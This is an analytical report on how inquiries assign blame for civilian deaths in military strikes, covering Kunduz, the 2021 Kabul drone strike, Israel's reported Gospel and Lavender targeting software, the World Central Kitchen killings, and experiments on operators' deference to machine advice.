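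Interviews were most useful for establishing what people had believed. Central Command found that no one in the aircraft or the ground force knew at any point during the strike that the target was a medical facility. In *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, says they "were trying to do the right thing". Witnesses had obvious reasons to say they had not known, since by the time of the investigation they knew they had destroyed a hospital and could be punished for it. But the message to Bagram supports them, because people who knew they were about to attack a protected site would have been unlikely to report its coordinates to their headquarters.

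Witnesses also had a reason to emphasize equipment failures, because commanders later counted them as a mitigating factor when deciding punishments. Senior officers had an incentive to emphasize the crew's mistakes instead. An investigator with only the interviews would have struggled to choose between these explanations.

Central Command said that the hospital had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. MSF said that it had put two of its flags on the roof the day before the strike and that the hospital was one of the few lit buildings in the city. Both accounts may be accurate, because a flag that is easy to recognise in daylight can be unrecognisable through a night sensor, and lights do not identify a building as a hospital.

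### Whether the equipment passes the but-for test

Without the sensor error, the crew probably would not have attacked the hospital. If the system had pointed at the NDS building from the start, they would have seen a large building where they expected one and had little reason to look for another. They considered the hospital as a target only because the sensors were pointing at a field nearby.

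The system's first error and the crew's later choice were both but-for causes of the strike. The system corrected itself before anyone fired, but the crew set aside the correct data, as the crew of the Vincennes had. Without the first error, though, there would have been no wrong building to return to. The first error may also have made the crew's mistake more likely, because they had just watched the system point at an empty field and had some reason to distrust it when it pointed somewhere new. This is a guess about their reasoning, since Campbell said only that they remained fixated on the physical description, but the interviewers could have asked about it.

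"Equipment failure" may not be the right name for the sensor error, because a system that loses accuracy far outside its normal orbit may be working as designed. In that case the fault would lie in the crew's training, or in a display that did not warn them how uncertain the position was. An inquiry would need the system's specifications and a recording of the display to decide.

The case that the failed data link caused the attack is weaker. With a working link, the crew might have received the no-strike list in flight, and officers at Bagram could have watched the video. But officers there had both the list and the coordinates and still missed the match. Campbell said only that the lack of video and messages had made the confusion worse. On the public evidence, the broken link was a contributing factor, but nobody has shown that a working link would have kept the attack from starting.

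An automatic warning, which did not exist, might have made more difference than the data link. A computer can easily compare a set of coordinates with a list of protected places, so a check at Bagram could have raised an alarm within seconds of the crew's message. Somebody would still have had to radio the aircraft in the remaining minute. A copy of the list loaded onto the aircraft before take-off would not have depended on the radio or the data link.

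#### Different causes for different deaths

The attack lasted so long that the answer may differ from one victim to another. MSF first called the military at about 2:19, 11 minutes after the firing began. By the military's times, the firing continued for another 19 minutes, so nearly two-thirds of it came after the first warning. MSF's staff remembered that the intensive care unit was the first room hit and that the strikes then moved from the east end of the building to the west. Nothing that happened after 2:19 can have caused the first deaths, but a faster response might have prevented some of the later ones.

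The data link matters more in this second period. Central Command said it was at first unclear who was attacking the hospital, and the messages had to pass through several levels of command. Live video from the gunship, along with its position, might have quickly shown who was attacking. Central Command called the steps several people took in this period "inadequate", but its summary does not estimate how many people died after the first call.

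### The demand for an independent inquiry

Four days after the attack, MSF called for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. No government had ever used the commission, which needs the consent of the states concerned to investigate. MSF (2015) reported in November that the commission was willing but that neither the United States nor Afghanistan had agreed. MSF (2016) reported that the request was still unanswered the following April.

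The United States replied, in effect, that existing inquiries were enough. Soon after the strike, the White House said that President Obama had confidence in the investigations by the Pentagon, NATO and the Afghan government. Central Command later stressed that Hickman and the two generals who assisted him came from outside Afghanistan, to give an objective view, and that they had full access to classified information.

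This protected the inquiry from some personal loyalties, but the military was still investigating itself. Campbell commanded the force under investigation, ordered the inquiry, approved its report and then decided what to do about 12 of the 16 people it identified. That made him unlikely to be the best judge of whether his command's procedures were to blame.

An outside commission would have had a different weakness, because it would have needed American cooperation to learn what the aircrew saw. MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but he acknowledged that "We don't have the view from the cockpit". A commission could, however, have chosen its own questions. MSF wanted to know which forces could see the intended target, how many warnings Afghan soldiers had sent during the attack, and who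 should have called it off.

It could also have examined whether someone meant the gunship to hit the hospital. People could suspect this because an American official had asked MSF two days before the strike whether the Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital, and about 20 wounded Taliban were there on the night of the attack. The Afghan forces' correct coordinates for the NDS building are strong evidence that they did not deliberately misdirect the gunship, but outsiders have only the military's word for which coordinates the Afghan forces sent.

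The two sides also disagreed about the legal significance of the crew's ignorance. Campbell had concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. Central Command said that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF replied that a grave breach of the law does not require intent. Investigators therefore need to establish what the crew should have checked as well as what they knew.

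### The moral crumple zone

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can serve a similar purpose for machines. When a complex automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

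One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light indicated that it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. Many people nonetheless remember the accident as operator error. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving confused pilots in control.

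Parts of the Kunduz case fit this pattern. The official finding put human error first, and the known penalties fell on service members. The 16 included the following outcomes:

- Campbell's measures against the 12 he dealt with included suspension, removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining.
- Votel, who then led US Special Operations Command, acted against four people who had returned to the United States. He issued letters of reprimand or admonishment and sent three aircrew to boards that would review their flight certification.
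- Army Special Operations Command reprimanded one more and ordered recertification in that person's job.

One officer appears in both Campbell's group and the group that had gone home, so the numbers add up to 17. Nobody faced a court-martial. MSF said the punishments were out of proportion to the deaths.

The rest of the case fits Elish's idea badly. The military announced the equipment failures rather than hiding them to protect the technology. Its commanders treated the failures as a reason for leniency, so some of the blame that would otherwise have fallen on people was shifted to the machines. The 16 also included a general, which suggests that the inquiry looked beyond those closest to the firing. The crew had more control than the operators Elish describes usually do. They could have asked for a better description, believed the corrected coordinates or held their fire when they saw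 nothing hostile at the building.

Her idea is more convincing if it covers procedures as well as machines. This crew did not have the no-strike list because it launched early, and staff at the headquarters, who had the list, failed to notice that the target was on it. The published account of the discipline does not show whether any of the 16 were responsible for the hurried launch or the oversight at headquarters.

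The moral crumple zone is difficult to use as evidence because blame is misplaced only if the operators had little control, which an investigation has to find out. An inquiry's decision to blame operators does not show that it blamed them wrongly. Elish's argument is better used as a reason to check how much time, information and authority the operators had before accepting "human error" as an explanation.

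### A similar mistake in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. The military had intelligence that another attack was coming and that a white Toyota Corolla might be involved. Its analysts followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car held water.

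The military at first described a successful strike on a bomber. The New York Times used security-camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's family and colleagues to show that he had spent the day on ordinary errands. Central Command then admitted the mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul and reported in November. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. Analysts who expected a bomb mistook water being loaded for explosives. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said said a viewer could easily have missed it. The Pentagon punished nobody.

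In his public explanation, Said did not attribute any part of the error to AI. The case is a useful comparison because people might blame software for similar steps in a later case: a match on a weak feature, an innocent object mistaken for a threat, and reviewers who did not challenge the first identification. If a program had labelled the Toyota that day, many people would have assumed that the label caused the deaths. An investigator would have had to show that the analysts relied on the label, because they could have made the same mistake without it.

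Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. This might also have helped in Kunduz, where the crew had to choose between two buildings and everyone they consulted was working from the same description.

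## Insider testimony: reporting on algorithmic targeting in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about the software that helped Israel choose targets in Gaza comes from intelligence officers who spoke to reporters anonymously. They described how the military handled thousands of targets, whereas the Kunduz and Kabul inquiries each examined a single attack. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, both Israeli, published the main accounts during the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In November 2023 they reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to attack, and in April 2024 on Lavender, which rates people.

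### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could. Its recommended targets include the homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. One former officer said a person looks at every target before an attack but need not spend long on it. A source from the army's targeting division said its staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

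Some of this comes from on-the-record statements. The military said on November 2, 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-assisted "machine" generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year the army had once found there.

+972 Magazine also inferred the Gospel's influence from the number of strikes. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Sources said that in earlier wars the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks. Software that kept finding new targets would explain why it did not run out again, but so would a broader definition of a target. By the military's count, almost half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets",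 the sources' term for high-rises and public buildings that the army attacks mainly to pressure civilians. The army had also begun to bomb the homes of junior militants. People made both policy decisions, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel.

### How Lavender rated people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI that generated human targets. They described a process with these steps:

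1. The software learned the characteristics of known militants from data about them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a machine might look for, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address.
2. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
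3. People whose ratings passed a threshold became potential targets. At the peak there were 37,000 of them.
4. For a suspected junior militant, an officer checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on this.
5. Other programs linked the man to a family home and alerted an officer when he entered it. One of these programs was called "Where's Daddy?".
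6. Officers chose a weapon and compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit. One source put the limit for a junior militant at 15 civilians and another at 20.

The army then bombed the house, usually at night. Sources said it preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there.

The military would not have counted many of the resulting deaths as errors. If Lavender correctly identified a junior militant and ten relatives died with him, the deaths were within its limit. Lavender may still have been a cause of those deaths, because it supplied his name. A mistaken rating adds a different kind of harm, in which the army bombs a family with no militant in the house.

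### What the officers were in a position to know

The article's claims have different numbers of sources behind them, and each would need a different record to confirm it.

| Claim | Who made it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four sources | The dated lists and thresholds |
| About 10% of them were not militants | Sources citing an internal check | The sample and the checkers' criteria |
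| Review took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work | A log of when officers opened and approved each file |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two sources, who gave different numbers | The written orders |
| Junior militants were attacked only with unguided bombs | Three sources | Records of the weapons used |

B. is a strong witness to how he spent about 20 seconds on each target, but a weaker one to what other people did. His account is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on him, since he said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval. It also helps that he partly defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another source admitted that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

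Fortune (2024) noted that the article named none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Guardian published a similar report at the same time, but The Conversation notes that it used the same sources, so it is not independent confirmation. Later summaries can also give a false impression of agreement. For example, a yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, takes its description of what the two systems do from the earlier investigations.

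The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. Sources said the army approved Lavender's lists for automatic use about two weeks into the war. One said everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking programs only a few weeks later. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, and that the army then stopped it to save bombs. If E. is right, much of that bombing took place before the army gave its approval, when Lavender was officially still an auxiliary tool and officers were supposedly checking its output. The accounts may describe different units, or someone may have misremembered. An investigator looking at a strike in the second week would need to know which account was true of the unit that ordered it.

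### What the 10% measured

According to +972 Magazine, the approval came after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was correct for 90% of them. After that, officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

The sample was large enough to estimate the error rate fairly precisely. If it contained 300 people, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 7% to 13%. The main doubts are about what the staff counted as correct and whether the result still applied later.

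The check tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The article does not describe the checkers' criteria, but if they used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

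The error rate also depends on the threshold, which B. said officers lowered on days when they had run out of targets. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30% are not militants. The list now contains 5,000 mistakes among 30,000 names, or about 17%, although the software has not changed. If the rating works at all, lowering the threshold raises the error rate.

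B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking whether a sample of named men belong to Hamas could easily miss these mistakes, because a named man may be a member while someone else is carrying his phone. The check of the target's sex would catch the mistake only if the phone had passed to a woman.

For these reasons, multiplying 37,000 by 10% does not give the number of people whom Israel killed by mistake because of Lavender. The calculation applies a rate from one sample to the longest version of a list that kept changing. The result, 3,700, includes people whom the army never attacked and leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in the strikes.

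### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. Its statement, which appears in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), makes these points:

- The IDF does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.
- Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It produces up-to-date information on members of armed groups and is not a list of people whom the army may attack.
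- Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own directives, which add further restrictions.
- Commanders weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, using what they know at the time. They do not approve such harm by category, and the IDF does not carry out a strike when the expected harm is excessive.
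- Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and the IDF's legal policy on this did not change during the war.
- Unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and aircraft systems calculate where to release them. Most of the munitions that Israel used were guided.
- Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, while the IDF tries to reduce harm to them and investigates exceptional incidents.
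- The IDF has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF also told +972 Magazine that such tools only assist officers, and denied that a "kill list" existed. A spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender a few days later, according to UPI (2024). In June 2024 the IDF published an explanation of both tools, in which it objected that the media reports relied on unidentified sources (IDF, 2024).

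The IDF and the officers therefore agree that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff use it. They disagree partly about how staff use it. The IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, and staff may not always follow directives. A log of which files an analyst opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of what analysts did than either statement.

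The witnesses and the IDF directly contradict each other about prediction, since a rating of how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction. Besides the testimony of its six witnesses, +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine that learns from known militants and ranks other people by their similarity to them, and said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The article does not report that he called the machine Lavender, so the IDF could be right about Lavender itself. But the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's broader claim that it uses no such system.

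### What later reporting confirmed and changed

The Washington Post later published its own investigation. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They listed some of the same grounds for suspicion as the Unit 8200 commander's book, such as sharing WhatsApp groups and changing address often, and added another, having one's name in Hamas files. This supports the earlier account, although nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether any of the three had also spoken to +972 Magazine.

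The newer reporting also dates Lavender to 2020, whereas +972 Magazine wrote that the army had developed it to create human targets in the current war. It describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that received estimates from several algorithms and that analysts could query. If so, the two systems were not cleanly divided into one for buildings and one for people, and an analyst could have received a mistaken Lavender score through the Gospel without ever opening Lavender.

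According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether their intelligence came from human analysts or from software. A commander who approved a strike based on such a report could truthfully tell investigators that he did not know whether AI was involved.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF, in its reply to the Post, said its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. Even if the tools made individual strikes more accurate, they could still have led to more deaths across the campaign if they allowed the army to attack many more homes. Testing the IDF's claim would require error rates for targets chosen with and without the tools, which it has not published.

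Some of Human Rights Watch's evidence did not come from insiders. The military had apparently published data by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website, including the surnames of the largest extended families in each block, but this data concerned a tool for monitoring evacuations. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed that tool along with Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?, and criticised their reliance on faulty data and inexact approximations. It had sent the military detailed questions in May and had received no answer by September, according to its *Gaza*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

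### From a list of names to a particular death

Evidence that the military used Lavender and that the software made mistakes at some rate does not establish that it contributed to a particular death. Officers who worked with Lavender can say from experience that the army used it. They can also report an error rate from an internal check, though they may not know how the checkers calculated it.

To connect Lavender to one death, an investigator would have to establish that the software had marked the man, that his rating exceeded that day's threshold, that an officer acted on the mark, and that this decision led to the bombing of the house. Someone who approved dozens of names a day at 20 seconds each is unlikely to remember one of them, and probably never learned who died. Families in Gaza know who died but not why the army chose the house. The +972 Magazine investigation of the Gospel describes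 a strike on October 22, 2023 that killed 21 members of the journalist Ahmed Alnaouq's family, none of them militants, but does not establish whether any software had recommended their home as a target.

The sources discussed some identifiable attacks, including those on the Hamas commanders Ayman Nofal and Wisam Farhat. But both men were senior, and one source said that senior targets were the ones worth an officer's time to verify. The strikes that outsiders can identify may therefore be those in which Lavender had the least influence.

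The testimony is more useful for estimating the probability of necessity across a whole class of strikes. This is the chance that a strike would not have happened without the software's recommendation. B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and did not know who they were. If he is right, the army would have had few of their names without Lavender, so the probability of necessity for strikes on them would be high. It would be lower in the first two weeks, when the several thousand people in the tracking programs included members of an elite Hamas force, anti-tank fighters and everyone who had entered Israel on October 7. The army may have known many of those names from other sources. The policy of bombing junior militants at home was also a but-for cause in every case.

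An official statement that AI helped to choose targets may not establish that it contributed to a particular death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died when American forces bombed a parked car in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command's chief technology officer had said that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's strikes on more than 85 sites. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in this case, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. If the military cannot know this, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American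 civilian harm assessments and reports that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

### The World Central Kitchen inquiry

Israel has an official body that could connect software to a particular death. The General Staff's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism reviews what the IDF calls exceptional incidents. It works outside the chain of command, soldiers must cooperate with it, and it reports to the chief of staff and the Military Advocate General, the IDF's chief legal officer. Criminal investigators cannot use its report as evidence and have to start again.

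Its best-known case is the attack of April 1, 2024, in which Israeli forces killed seven people working for the food charity World Central Kitchen. One was an Australian, Zomi Frankcom, and Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to review Israel's response. He had no power to compel anyone, but he met the head of the mechanism and watched the complete 90-minute drone video, without sound. Australia's foreign ministry published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024).

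The charity was escorting trucks of food to a warehouse when a locally hired guard on one truck fired into the air. Officers at the Israeli brigade, watching by drone, concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. They asked to attack the escort vehicles at the warehouse, but their superiors refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid. A drone operator then mistook something a driver was putting into a vehicle for a gun. The vehicle carrying the real gunmen drove north, and the brigade stopped pursuing it. The brigade attacked the charity's three vehicles one after another as they drove south, while survivors moved from each wreck to the next vehicle.

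The mechanism finished its first investigation in less than 72 hours, and Binskin thought it had identified most of the major issues. The IDF's public statement on April 5 was much less complete. It left out four things that the mechanism had found:

- Southern Command had not passed the details of the approved convoy down to the brigade and the drone operator.
- A separate vehicle with up to four gunmen had driven north.
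- The charity's markings on the vehicle roofs were invisible to the drone operators at night.
- The first strike resulted from misidentification, but firing on the second and third vehicles broke the IDF's own rules, because nobody had made a new identification.

The last omission concerns the cause of most of the deaths. Binskin thought that one person had probably died in the first strike and six in the other two. IDF spokesmen disclosed the omitted points only in later interviews. The mechanism can evidently find much more than it makes public, so a public statement that doesn't mention software is weak evidence that software played no part.

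The DFAT report does not mention AI or targeting software either. It does include confirmation from the head of the mechanism that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas using only the drone operators' video. If that is correct, no score from a system like Lavender led to the identification. The report does not cover whether software labelled objects in the video, and Binskin could not hear how the operators discussed what they saw because he did not have the sound. On the published evidence, people misread a video because they expected to see Hamas. The information that could have corrected them was in an annex to an order that had not reached them.

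#### The decision to close the case

In August 2026 Israel's military prosecutors closed the case without a criminal investigation. Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) reports that they found serious failures but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. By then the mechanism had reviewed about 150 incidents.

The newer explanation makes the charity look more responsible than Binskin's does. It includes the vehicles' departure from the agreed route when they turned south, which Binskin found played no part because the officers had already decided to attack. It also describes the IDF's attempts to contact the charity as unsuccessful, but in Binskin's account an Israeli liaison office reached the charity's American headquarters, which then reached a worker in Gaza. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns", but the exchange was too slow and apparently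 continued after the attack.

Britain, Canada and Australia called Israel's decision to close its probe into the killing of seven World Central Kitchen workers "shameful", according to *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen* (Chatelle, 2026). The charity asked for an independent investigation because it did not believe the IDF could credibly investigate itself.

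On the same day, prosecutors ordered criminal investigations into two other cases, including the deaths of a young girl, Hind Rajab, and the two paramedics who went to help her. *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026) reports that the military then said it could give no further details from its fact-finding review of her case because of the criminal investigation. The public can therefore learn less from a more serious inquiry, at least for a time.

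The mechanism may also never examine the strikes that the Lavender sources described, because it reviews exceptional incidents. By their account, an attack that killed a junior militant and 12 of his relatives was routine and within the limit.

### Whether any inquiry has blamed software

Airwars wrote in March 2026 that Israel had never officially accepted that it had killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes. When the IDF closed the World Central Kitchen case five months later, the reasons it gave concerned human misidentification and did not mention software. Human Rights Watch criticised the tools in general but did not say that they contributed to a particular death. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, discussed Lavender and the Gospel in a report to the Human Rights Council, but the report examined the responsibility of companies that do business with Israel, not the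 cause of any one strike. None of these bodies has published a finding that software caused or contributed to an identified death in Gaza.

Technology suppliers can investigate too, because some of the data passes through their computers, but they may see only part of how an army uses their products. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* describes a recording, obtained by +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which an Israeli colonel told an audience in 2024 that the army used Amazon's cloud service and AI tools from Microsoft and Google. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, where an army would probably keep its most sensitive work.

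That September, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had reviewed its own business records, not the content of the customer's data, so it could confirm that the unit was using its storage but not whether anyone had used the recordings to choose a target.

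## Experiments on operators and comparisons across many strikes

The officers who worked with Lavender could describe how quickly they approved its names, but they could not know what they would have decided without it. Psychologists can measure how a machine's advice changes a group's decisions by recording those decisions before and after the machine gives it. Researchers can also compare strikes from before and after a military introduced a system. Both methods produce rates across many decisions, so an investigator explaining one death has to judge whether those rates apply to it.

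### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had volunteers play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteer saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the volunteer could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded the volunteers that a mistake could kill children, and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong. The volunteers did not learn during the game whether their answers were right.

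In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. When the answers matched, they almost never changed their minds. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3%. A humanlike appearance made little difference, and the rate was still 65.1% when the machine's answers appeared in a text box.

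These rates are very high, but the task was a memory test that left people unsure of what they had seen. They could not reopen a file, ask for another picture or consult a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with trained personnel. The experiment still shows that high stakes and a warning that the machine can err are not enough to make people sceptical of it.

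### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. A journal published the results in 2024. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw an opinion, randomly right or wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

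Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, which includes switches to the right answer that good advice should produce. The likelihood of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence in the technology. The differences are modest, so an operator's familiarity with AI would be a poor guide to what they did in a particular strike.

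Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also under 26 and had attended university. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. An investigator who wants to know how often a false label misleads people needs the rates for wrong advice alone, which were 8.3% and 18.2% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

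One reason for caution is that the civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, while the cadets got 77%. The civilians were doing little better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser. The adjustment includes practice scores but may not remove their whole effect. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

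Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a reliable machine, and they think it was more common than automation bias. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right, and a cadet who kept that answer was following the advice. Four of the nine versions of each round had an AI adviser, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds would have received AI advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them.

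### From a rate to the probability of necessity

To calculate the probability of necessity, an investigator needs to know how often people would have struck without the recommendation. These experiments can provide a version of that rate because participants answered before they heard the advice.

Suppose that a target is civilian and a machine wrongly calls it an enemy. In the first robot experiment, about 28% of first answers were wrong. If the other 72% of people reversed their answers at the average rate of 58.3%, about 70% would end up wrong. The probability of necessity for a mistake would be

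(0.70 − 0.28) / 0.70 = 0.60

For the aircraft test, one can use the error rate in the practice rounds as the rate without advice and add the people who followed wrong advice.

| | Robot experiment | West Point cadets | Civilians of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without advice | 28% | 23% | 48% |
| Wrong after wrong advice | 70% | 31% | 66% |
| Probability of necessity | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

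Under a "more likely than not" standard, the robot experiment would support a finding that the advice was necessary for the mistake, but the aircraft test would not. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but they also made about half as many mistakes on their own. When a cadet did end up wrong, the advice was therefore just as likely to have been necessary as it was for a civilian. Evidence that an operator was well trained and hard to mislead does not show that the software played a small part in the operator's error.

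All three numbers are rough and probably somewhat too high. People in the robot experiment were less likely to reverse an answer that was correct, or one that spared the target. The practice rounds in the aircraft test had clear pictures and no time limit, so people probably made more unaided mistakes in the real rounds. The calculation also assumes nobody dropped a wrong answer after the AI agreed with it.

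An investigator could improve on these averages with evidence about the individual reviewer. In the first robot experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been 66% confident on average, while those who changed it had been 49% confident. A note recording how sure a reviewer was of a target before seeing the software's assessment would therefore be better evidence about that reviewer's decision than a larger survey would.

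### Advice from a machine or from a person

The most realistic experiment so far found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of the interface and functions of a targeting system in military use. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when many bystanders might be harmed. Adding explanations to the system's output reduced the aversion. In a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), one of the researchers on what appears to be the same study writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher also objects that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

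That complaint is fair, and the study is a good reason not to assume soldiers defer to machines. But the essay compares software with an officer supplying the information, and in a real campaign there may be no officer with the same information. Suppose reviewers approve 80 of every 100 targets that officers propose and 60 of every 100 that software proposes. The reviewers are averse to the software, but if no officer would have found the software's 100 targets, its proposals still led to 60 strikes that would not otherwise have happened. According to the Lavender officer called B., the junior militants in Gaza were targets of this kind.

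Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, also compared human and machine advisers, but let people get used to them first. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war, on a five-option scale. The assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot, 49% changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human.

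The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The researchers had no group that answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because they were asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also have missed a fairly large difference between the advisers.

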